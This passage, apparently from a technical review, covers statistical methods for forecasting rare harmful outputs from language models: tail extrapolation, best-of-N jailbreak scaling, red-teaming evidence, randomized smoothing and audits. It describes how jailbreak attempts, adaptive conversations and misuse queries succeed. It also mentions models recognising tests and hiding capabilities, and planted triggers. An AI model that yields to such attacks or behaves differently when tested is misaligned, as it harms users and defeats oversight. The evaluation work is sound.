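For the misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine questions about biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the dangerous information for each chemical or question. The researchers used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their underlying base models.

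Measuring tiny elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which the model calculates directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* criticises this shortcut because a model can reveal the same information in many other words, and proposes importance sampling instead.

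They compared the straight line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of extrapolating from the highest ones. The errors below are average differences between forecast and result, measured in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecasts were off by a factor of ten on average.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
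| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The straight line was clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The straight line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time. A larger evaluation set improved the straight line's forecasts much more than the baseline's.

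In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained the key information. The average error in forecasting the worst query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in evaluation. This forecast was easier because the deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the elicitation probabilities were higher.

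To study misaligned answers, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The errors for the worst system prompt look small partly because a high probability has little room to rise. Where no prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 0.19 for the straight line and 0.28 for the baseline. When they averaged each prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A multiple-choice answer may also be weak evidence of how a model would act in a real task.

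The forecasts helped somewhat in planning a search for failures. Jones and colleagues imagined a red team with a fixed budget choosing between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much. Across 223 settings, the forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. This rose to 79% when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

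### Where the straight line goes wrong

The forecast is based on only ten points, and the highest has the most influence on it. If the riskiest request in the worked example had an elicitation probability of 0.5% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million requests would be 50% instead of 18%.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) separate this noise from errors that depend on the shape of the tail. The noise tends to make forecasts too high. The fit assigns the riskiest of 1,000 requests a rarity of 1 in 1,001, but its average rarity on the fit's logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800, so high scores look more common than they are. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

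The tail can also bend away from a straight line. A normal variable lands more than three standard deviations above its mean once in 741 draws, more than four once in 31,600 and more than five once in 3.5 million. A straight line through the first two points puts the third at one in 1.3 million, which overestimates the risk. Normal distributions satisfy the theorem with the Gumbel form, so the theorem alone doesn't justify a straight line over several powers of ten. If the tail is heavier than exponential, it bends the other way and the line underestimates the risk.

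Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts that WildChat had marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The models were fairly small and the measure is narrow, but the prompts came from real users and were probably more varied than the misuse queries used by Jones and colleagues, who generated all the queries for each question from a single instruction.

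Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### Many attempts at the same request

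An attacker can also keep trying to get an answer to one harmful request. Early work measured the share of requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the negative logarithm of this share fell roughly as a power of $N$. Power laws fitted to 1,000 attempts predicted the share at 7,200 attempts with errors of 6.3% for image inputs and 2.5% for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with higher final success rates.

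A power law is puzzling here because, if each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability $e$, the chance that all $N$ fail is $(1-e)^N$, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain that the power law comes from averaging over requests. The easy requests succeed within a few attempts, leaving a shrinking group with very low success probabilities. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average chance of failure follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of single-attempt success probabilities near zero behaves like $e^{b-1}$. For Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than any power law because the model had no such group of very resistant requests.

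The spread of probabilities therefore matters more than their average. In each row below, the average chance of success on one attempt is 1%. The middle rows use a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how many requests have probabilities close to zero.

| How the probabilities vary across requests | Requests broken after 1 attempt | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
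|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests at 1% | 1% | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Beta, $\alpha = 1$ | 1% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Beta, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 1% | 30% | 55% | 71% |
| 1% always succeed, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Because one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, make a small number $n$ of attempts at every request and fit a beta distribution to the success counts. They then extend the observed result to $N$ attempts:

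$$\text{share unbroken after } N \approx \text{share unbroken after } n \times \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 70% of requests survive 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.2, about 44% should survive 1,000. The paper describes a small $\alpha$ as a sign of rapidly growing risk, but by this formula a small $\alpha$ means the risk grows slowly.

The test covered 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two models and two automatic graders. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method that took each request's observed success rate as its true one was off by 12.04 points, because it assumed that any request that failed in all 100 attempts would never succeed. The better method's forecasts were still too low, which is the dangerous direction, in nine of the twelve combinations of attack, model and grader.

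These figures forecast what the grader will report, including its false alarms, which accumulate over many attempts. The fitted distribution is specific to one set of requests and one kind of attack, so it may not hold for others.

A plain beta distribution implies that every request eventually breaks. Feng, Liu and colleagues therefore offer a version where some requests never break, so the share broken levels off below 100%. A hundred attempts per request are too few to determine what share never breaks, yet the forecast for a million attempts depends on it. Later papers raise other doubts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that the extrapolation requires attempts that really differ.

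### Checking a forecast

A developer can test an extrapolation on data already collected. They split the requests at random into a small set and a large one, fit the line to the small set, and compare the forecast with the highest scores in the large set. Repeating this with many splits shows the typical error and whether forecasts tend to be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that one large set can check several deployment sizes, because the tenth-highest score among 10,000 requests is roughly the highest score one would expect among 1,000. A developer whose forecasts from 100 requests to 1,000 fail has little reason to trust one from 1,000 to a million.

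The split between evaluation and deployment data must resemble the real gap between testing and deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks* took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, used 30% as the evaluation set and the rest as the deployment set, and forecast the worst case among the unseen deployment queries. The forecasts were close, but nearly every request had rewordings in both sets, and the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set.

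After release, the developer can compare the forecast with the highest elicitation probabilities in real traffic and update it. Jones and colleagues suggest doing this to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

Splitting the data cannot reveal a kind of request that is missing from all of it. Suppose that one request in 100,000 belongs to a second population, on which the assistant fails half the time. There is a 99% chance that the 1,000 requests in the worked example include none of these. In that case, the fitted line and every check on it stay the same, and the developer still expects about 12 requests a day with an elicitation probability of 50% or more, when there are actually about 10,000.

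Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can succeed if scores on common requests carry little information about rare ones. They propose instead training the model until forecasts from small sets match the results on large ones. They tested this on a small model that had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained a few. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the model far less likely to reveal the password in response to the worst prompts.

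A model could also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in more than 8,000 longer answers from each of their larger trained models and found no leaks. But the training sets included the same kinds of attack as the tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would help with kinds of requests the developer has never sampled.

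## Red teaming compared with random testing

If developers want to learn about kinds of requests that no sample contains, they have to look for them. Red teamers use the system's response to each input to choose the next one. They can quickly find failures that random tests would almost certainly miss, but their results don't show how often the system fails in use.

### Existence and rate

Suppose the chat assistant's developer hires ten experts for a week to try to get dangerous chemical instructions out of it. They make 4,000 attempts, and 12 succeed. If other testers repeat one of these attempts and get the same result, the claim that the assistant cannot give such instructions is false, however many random tests it has passed. The bound of 3 in 10,000 from the random tests still holds, because the requests the experts found may be extremely rare in the test distribution.

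Kaur separates whether a model can produce a harmful output at all from how often it does. If testing a model that can't produce harmful outputs would yield a reproduced success only 1% of the time, perhaps through a grading error, then a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 100. A clean run of random tests hardly changes those odds. Kaur warns against comparing the factor of 100 with the likelihood ratios for failure rates, because they measure evidence about different questions.

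The experts' attack success rate is 12 in 4,000, or 0.3%. It would have been much higher if they had spent the rest of the week on small variations of their first success, even though the assistant would have been just as safe.

Importance sampling can correct for a deliberate choice of inputs, but it needs the weight $D(x)/Q(x)$, where $Q(x)$ is the probability that the tester would choose input $x$. An expert's $Q(x)$ is unknown, because she can't say how likely she was to think of a particular wording. Learning from earlier tests doesn't by itself prevent the correction, since a program can use earlier results to choose each test and still record the probability of choosing it, as the cross-entropy method does.

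The developer can still use the experts' work to get a lower bound on the failure rate. Suppose a search of a billion logged requests finds 50 of the kind the experts used to make the assistant fail, and the assistant fails on 40% of that kind. The overall failure rate is then at least about 2 in 100 million, or 20 failures a day. Other kinds of failure can only add to this, and the experts' results give no upper bound on how much.

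### Attackers who adapt

So far we have assumed that the input distribution $D(x)$ is fixed and that the developer can sample from it. An attacker searches for inputs that make the system behave unsafely, so the distribution of the attacker's inputs depends on the system.

Suppose attackers send the assistant 100,000 requests a day and 1,000 succeed, 900 of them with the same wording. The developer blocks that wording and replays the previous day's traffic, and only 100 attacks succeed. But if the people who sent the 900 blocked attacks switch to a wording that still works, the number of successes could return to 1,000 a day. The replay correctly measured how the new system handles the old attacks, but people had chosen those attacks because they worked on the old system.

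Any fixed list of attacks has the same problem. In 2025, researchers reported that defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks failed when attackers adapted to those defences. A low attack success rate on an old list is therefore weak evidence that a new system will withstand people who study it.

### The older dispute in software testing

Software engineers argued for decades about whether to choose tests at random or aim them at likely faults. One common way of aiming them is partition testing, in which the tester divides the inputs into classes and tries at least one from each. If the program fails on a share $\theta$ of all inputs and a share $\theta_i$ of class $i$, the chances of finding at least one failure are

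$$\text{random: } 1-(1-\theta)^n \qquad\qquad \text{partition: } 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tests in class $i$ and the $n_i$ add up to $n$. With 1,000 equally common classes, one of which always fails, one test per class is certain to find the failure. A thousand random tests find it 63% of the time, and partition testing can't do much better than this by comparison when the classes are equally common and get one test each.

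In 1984, Duran and Ntafos simulated a less tidy case, with classes of varying size. About one class in fifty failed almost always, and the others failed less than 5% of the time. Partition testing was only slightly better than random testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, report that 32 random tests were as good on average as 25 partition tests. The random tests could easily take less work, since nobody has to design the classes.

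Hamlet and Taylor expected to find conditions that favoured partition testing more. They varied the number of classes, the share of classes that failed often and how uniformly the members of a class behaved, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. Partition testing's advantage grew a little when the failure-prone classes were rare among random inputs. They concluded that it gains that advantage only by putting more tests where failures are likely, so testers have to know something about where to look. They suggested concentrating on "suspicious" parts of a program, such as those written by the least experienced programmer or changed late.

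These simulations are a poor guide to how much a skilled red team can gain. In the case from Duran and Ntafos, the program failed on about 4% of inputs, a rate Hamlet and Taylor themselves considered far too high for released software. Random tests find failures easily at that rate, but knowing where to look helps much more when failures are much rarer.

Hamlet and Taylor's other conclusion, that success at finding failures doesn't provide confidence in a program, holds up better. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million clean tests that represent normal use. One clean test in each of 100 classes supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 25, however well the tester chose the classes. Tests aimed at known faults also lose their significance once programmers have repaired those faults.

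### How reliable the repaired system is

Finding more failures doesn't always make a system more reliable. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compare methods by the failure rate that remains after programmers have repaired everything the tests exposed. They treat a fault as the set of failing inputs that one repair removes. Let fault $i$ cause a failure with probability $q_i$ in each use and probability $d_i$ in each directed test. If every repair works and the faults don't overlap, the expected failure rate after $T$ tests is

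$$\text{directed: } \sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T \qquad\qquad \text{random: } \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T$$

Each term is a fault's contribution to the failure rate multiplied by the chance that the tests missed it. For a single rare fault, directed testing does better if $d$ times the number of directed tests the budget allows is greater than $q$ times the number of random tests it allows. If an expert's attempt costs 100 times as much as a random test, the attempt must be more than 100 times as likely to hit the fault for directed testing to do better.

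Now suppose the chat assistant has one common fault, triggered by one request in 10,000, and 500 obscure faults, each triggered by one request in 100 million. The red team is very good at finding the obscure faults but rarely tries ordinary requests.

| | Red team | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per test of triggering the common fault | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance per test of triggering a given obscure fault | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
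| Expected number of faults found in 5,000 tests | 497 | 0.4 |
| Failure rate before any repairs | 10.5 in 100,000 | 10.5 in 100,000 |
| Expected failure rate after repairs | 10.0 in 100,000 | 6.6 in 100,000 |

The red team repairs nearly 500 faults and lowers the failure rate by 5%. The random tests will probably find nothing, but they have a 39% chance of finding the one fault that causes most of the failures, so they lower the rate by 37% on average. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

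Even good intuition about faults may not be enough to reach a target failure rate. In one of their examples, a program has a large fault with a failure rate of 1% and five small ones of 0.1% each, and the tester wants to lower the total from 1.5% to 1%. This requires finding the large fault or all five small ones. Six random tests succeed 5.8% of the time. Six directed tests, one aimed at each fault, are certain to succeed if they always hit the small faults. If they hit each small fault half the time and the large one 1% of the time, they succeed only 4.1% of the time, even though each test aimed at a small fault is 500 times as likely to hit it as a random test.

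Frankl and colleagues count a fault as important only if people often trigger it in normal use. They say they leave aside the consequences of a failure, and they treat the $q_i$ in their formula as fixed, but an attacker can change them. Suppose attackers learn about the assistant's obscure faults and use each one until it accounts for one request in a million. The version that the red team repaired then fails on about 10 requests in 100,000, and the version repaired after random testing fails on about 56. A developer therefore needs some idea of who will be looking for the faults to decide which method makes a system safer.

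Frankl and colleagues think that when faults are extremely rare, only directed testing has any chance of finding them so they can be repaired. It can't show that the repairs were sufficient, because that would take more random tests than anyone could run.

### Searching with known probabilities

A search for failures can give a failure rate if a program runs it and records how it chose each test. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind did this with two simulated systems, a car that fails by hitting a wall and a humanoid robot that fails by falling over. The humanoid failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Its training had taken 300,000 episodes, and even a random test that long would have had a 6 or 7% chance of finding no failure.

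The researchers trained a neural network to predict how likely the system was to fail from a given starting situation. The finished systems failed too rarely to provide enough training data, so the researchers used failures from earlier in those systems' training, when failures were more common. To search for a failure, they drew many starting situations at random, ran the system only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the system failed.

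To estimate the failure rate, they drew a situation $x$ from the original distribution and kept it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure. They then weighted each failure in proportion to $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. If the predictions are right, the square root gives the smallest variance, because keeping situations with probability $f(x)$ would test those that fail only some of the time too rarely. If the predictions are wrong, the estimate is still right on average as long as $f(x)$ is never zero where failures occur.

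| Median or typical number of episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, at random | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the number needed to measure the rate by a factor of only 34. The reduction is smaller for measurement because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure that contributes to the rate, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

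Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the situations in which the systems had failed during training. This often found a failure of the humanoid sooner than random testing did. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those situations while still failing in others, so the replay found no failures. A developer who tests a new chat assistant only on old jailbreaks could likewise miss the failures that remain.

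The predictor worked because the finished systems failed in ways related to their earlier failures. If the predictor gives a new kind of failure too low a probability, most estimates of the failure rate will be too low, as with any bad proposal distribution. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests, which at worst doubles the amount of testing, and using their results if they find several failures.

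The weights depend only on the probability of keeping each situation, so nobody has to calculate how often it arises. A developer could treat logged chat requests in the same way, using a classifier to decide which ones to keep. This would measure the failure rate on past traffic with fewer tests. It can't measure the danger from an attacker who writes something new, and Uesato and colleagues likewise restricted their search to situations from the original distribution.

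### What a failed attack campaign proves

A red team that finds nothing has also produced evidence, but its strength depends on how often the same team would have succeeded against an unsafe system and against a safe one. Kaur calls these probabilities $q_1$ and $q_0$. After $n$ independent campaigns without a success, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

This is the formula for a clean benchmark run, with the red team's chances of success in place of the two failure rates. Kaur gives the example of a team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, or 3.17 bits of evidence. Someone who gave even odds that the system was unsafe should lower that probability from 50% to 10% after one failed campaign, 1.2% after two, and 0.14% after three.

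A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide 3.17 bits of evidence for distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. The campaign provides the same number of bits, but about a different claim. It helps to distinguish systems that this team can usually break from those that it usually can't, and we may learn very little from it about failures in ordinary use.

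At best, an attack success rate measures only $q_1$, and a high $q_1$ is no use if $q_0$ is equally high. The table adds a less successful team to Kaur's examples and shows what someone who starts at 50% should believe after one campaign.

| Chance of breaking an unsafe system | Chance of breaking a safe system | Probability that the system is unsafe after a failed campaign | After a successful campaign |
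|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 1% | 45% | 95% |

The team in the last row usually finds nothing, even against unsafe systems, so its failure is only weak evidence that a system is safe. But its success is stronger evidence that a system is unsafe than any other team's in the table. Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrations, and nobody has measured these rates for a published procedure.

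"Safe" here has to mean acceptable under a stated amount of red-teaming effort, because a determined team may eventually break almost anything. Suppose a team has a 5% chance per hour of breaking an unsafe system and a 0.2% chance per hour of breaking a safe one. Within 45 hours, it breaks about 90% of unsafe systems and 9% of safe ones. Within 1,000 hours, it breaks nearly all the unsafe systems and 86% of the safe ones. If the team couldn't break a system in 1,000 hours, that would be overwhelming evidence that the system was safe, but a report that it succeeded at some point in those hours would be very weak evidence that the system was unsafe. Developers therefore need to report how long the team worked as well as whether it succeeded.

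Kaur insists that a whole red-teaming campaign is one trial. If an expert makes 100 attempts, each based on the response to the last, counting them as 100 trials would exaggerate the evidence a hundredfold. A second trial requires someone else to start again without the first expert's notes. Even then, the two campaigns may not be fully independent, because experts who learned the same methods may overlook the same weakness.

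To measure $q_1$, the developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. The red team attacks it under the same conditions, ideally without knowing which model it is. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them.

A few campaigns against the control give only a rough estimate of $q_1$. Nine successes in ten campaigns give a 95% interval of about 55% to nearly 100%. With $q_0$ at 10%, a failed campaign would lower a 50% belief to 10% if $q_1$ were 90%, but only to 33% if $q_1$ were 55.5%. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires attacking a system known to be acceptable. Kaur advises using an upper limit for $q_0$ when it can't be estimated, since this understates the evidence from a failed campaign. The control must also respond to the attack as the target would. If the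 target recognises the test and hides what it can do, the success rate on the control makes a failed campaign look more reassuring than it is.

### Comparing attack success rates

People use attack success rates to rank systems and attack methods, even when they don't treat those rates as failure rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing two such rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The first condition requires a definition of success, a distribution of harmful goals, limits on what the attacker may do, and a rule for combining several attempts at one goal.

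The result of comparing attack methods can depend on how attempts are combined. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31% on the same Llama 2 model. The first rate is the share of goals for which the highest-scoring of 392 answers was harmful, while the second is based on a single answer per goal. Because extra tries alone raise the first rate, they liken the comparison to testing a medical treatment by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other.

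They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. A large study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, also counting any success in about 50 attempts, but only 31% for plain requests tried once. The two experiments used different graders, so the difference between 83% and 88% means little. Most of the jailbreaking method's apparent advantage over plain requests could have come from the number of attempts.

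Some of the requests weren't harmful. The 160 included a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works, which an AI system can answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests in the political activities category, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

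Using the same grader for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In their example, two systems each give a harmful answer to half of the requests, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%, because the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system. In practice, researchers found that graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

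Their criticism doesn't apply to red teaming that aims only to find examples of bad behaviour. One confirmed example is useful to the people who have to fix the system, whatever the success rate.

### Guarantees against small changes

Random tests can give a guarantee against an attacker if the developer builds the randomness into the system. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this for image classifiers. An attacker can choose the image but not the random noise that the system adds to it. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image, adds fresh noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer.

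Let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer has a probability of at most $p_B$, with $p_A$ greater than $p_B$. No change to the image smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can then alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

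The formula comes from asking which classifier would be easiest to fool. If we know only $p_A$ and set $p_B = 1-p_A$, the worst case is a classifier that gives the right answer on one side of a flat boundary and a wrong one on the other. The noisy copies then fall on the right side with probability $p_A$, so the image lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the boundary. Moving it straight towards the boundary by a distance $\delta$ lowers the probability to

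$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the value of $R$ when $p_B = 1-p_A$.

The developer estimates $p_A$ from random samples. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least $1 - 6.9/10{,}000$, or about 99.93%, which gives a radius $R$ of about 3.2$\sigma$. With 100,000 copies, $R$ rises only to about 3.8$\sigma$. Increasing the noise level $\sigma$ gives a larger radius, but the classifier must then recognise objects in noisier images.

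Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On 49% of test images, their classifier was correct and provably stayed correct under any change of size less than 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of about that size could alter one colour value in one pixel by half its range, or every colour value by about a third of a brightness step on the usual 256-step scale. On the other 51%, the classifier was wrong or had no guarantee for changes of that size.

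Attackers don't have to make small changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that this kind of noise certifies only a ball around each input, and researchers have developed other kinds for regions of other shapes. But someone attacking a chat assistant can write an entirely different request with the same purpose, and no natural measure of distance puts all such requests close together. The guarantee is also only that the answer stays the same, so it is worthless if the original answer was harmful.

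### Certificates for conversations

For language models, researchers have returned to averaging over a stated distribution, but of attacks instead of ordinary requests. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) define distributions over whole conversations and calculate bounds on the probability that a conversation drawn from one of them produces a catastrophic answer. They covered 68 harmful goals and prepared 100 related questions for each. Of these goals, 28 involved chemical or biological weapons and other dangerous substances, and 40 involved cybercrime.

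The researchers used four distributions for each goal. The simplest draws questions independently and adds known jailbreak text to some of them. Two others draw sequences of related questions, and in the last, each question depends on whether the model refused the previous one. A program makes every choice with stated probabilities, so even the adaptive conversations are independent draws from a distribution that the researchers can sample again, unlike conversations written by human red teamers.

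For each goal and distribution, Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated an exact 95% interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer. The table gives the median lower and upper limits over the 40 cybercrime goals.

| Model | Questions drawn independently | Questions chosen adaptively |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 57–83% |
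| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 39–68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9–31% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–7% |

The adaptive distribution was more dangerous for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B but less dangerous for DeepSeek-R1. Testing only with independent questions would have made Claude look much safer in this area than it was against the adaptive ones. These differences appeared even though one team designed the distributions from the same questions, so no single distribution can represent attackers in general.

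A clean run of 50 conversations gives an upper limit of 7.1%, the lowest possible with that many conversations. Nova Premier's results in the table are therefore as good as the experiment could show. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 clean conversations for each goal and distribution. Each model also has 272 intervals, so up to about 14 could be expected to miss the true value.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary tests underestimate the risk, partly because their own lower limits on the failure rate of conversations were often well above the share of single questions that got a catastrophic answer. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap exceeded five percentage points in 95 of the 160 cybercrime cases. But a conversation counts as a failure if any answer in it is catastrophic, so it has more chances to fail than a single question. Chouldechova and colleagues warn about this kind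 of mismatch. In a fairer comparison, against fixed conversations of five questions, only 16 cases had a gap that large. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither baseline is directly comparable.

The lower limits are more useful than the upper ones for judging the risk from attackers. If conversations drawn at random succeed at least 20% of the time, an attacker who can pick the best of them will do at least as well. An upper limit on the average doesn't limit the attacker's success in the same way. A hundred questions make up to ten billion sequences of five. If one sequence in a million always worked, the average success rate could still be close to zero, but an attacker would have 10,000 sequences to find. A summary for general readers by some of the same researchers, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, presents the method as an answer to the lack of confidence bounds on "worst-case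 conversational risks", but the bounds apply to the average over each distribution.

The certificates depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what is catastrophic, and they apply only to the model and filters that the researchers tested. They don't cover attacks that no one has discovered, but if a red team discovers a new kind of attack, the developer can define a distribution around it and measure how often it works.

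## Outside audits and systems that recognise tests

Most outside auditors have less control over which model and filters they test than researchers have in their own experiments. They have only black-box access, which means they can send requests and read the answers but see nothing else. To infer anything about safety from those answers, they have to make four assumptions that the answers can't confirm.

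| The auditor assumes that | This is wrong if |
|---|---|
| The audited system is the one people use | The public app adds instructions, filters or web searches that the auditor's version lacks |
| The system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it | The system recognises tests |
| The system has no hidden trigger | Its builder planted a secret input that changes its behaviour |
| The auditor fixed the plan in advance | The auditor chose tests, or decided when to stop, after seeing earlier results |

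### Testing the version that people use

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

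Anthropic responded that the testers had done part of the work through its developer interface, or API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them similar.

How strong that reply is depends on how many questions the testers asked. Suppose Claude was wrong 33% of the time through the API and 20% of the time on the website. With 50 questions for each, the testers would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, they would have needed about 170 questions for each, or fewer if they put the same questions to both versions.

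NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts every one except Google's Gemini gave some voters a list of candidates. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found such requests in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. But NPR was testing whether the refusals could fail, and unusual requests can show that. Anthropic also said that it had recently changed the standing instructions on Claude's website to improve these answers. An auditor using the API would miss that change, and one who had tested the website a month earlier would have tested it with the old instructions.

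The same dispute arose in 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on a test that used APIs. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, not one the public would ask about elections. The testers replied that developers build apps on these models, so voters may use them without knowing it. The API results are informative about apps that use the model without further safeguards, but they may not reflect how the company's own chatbot behaves. AlgorithmWatch, which studied chatbots' answers about German state elections, argues that researchers need more than API access to make their tests fully realistic.

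### One failure rate under test and another in use

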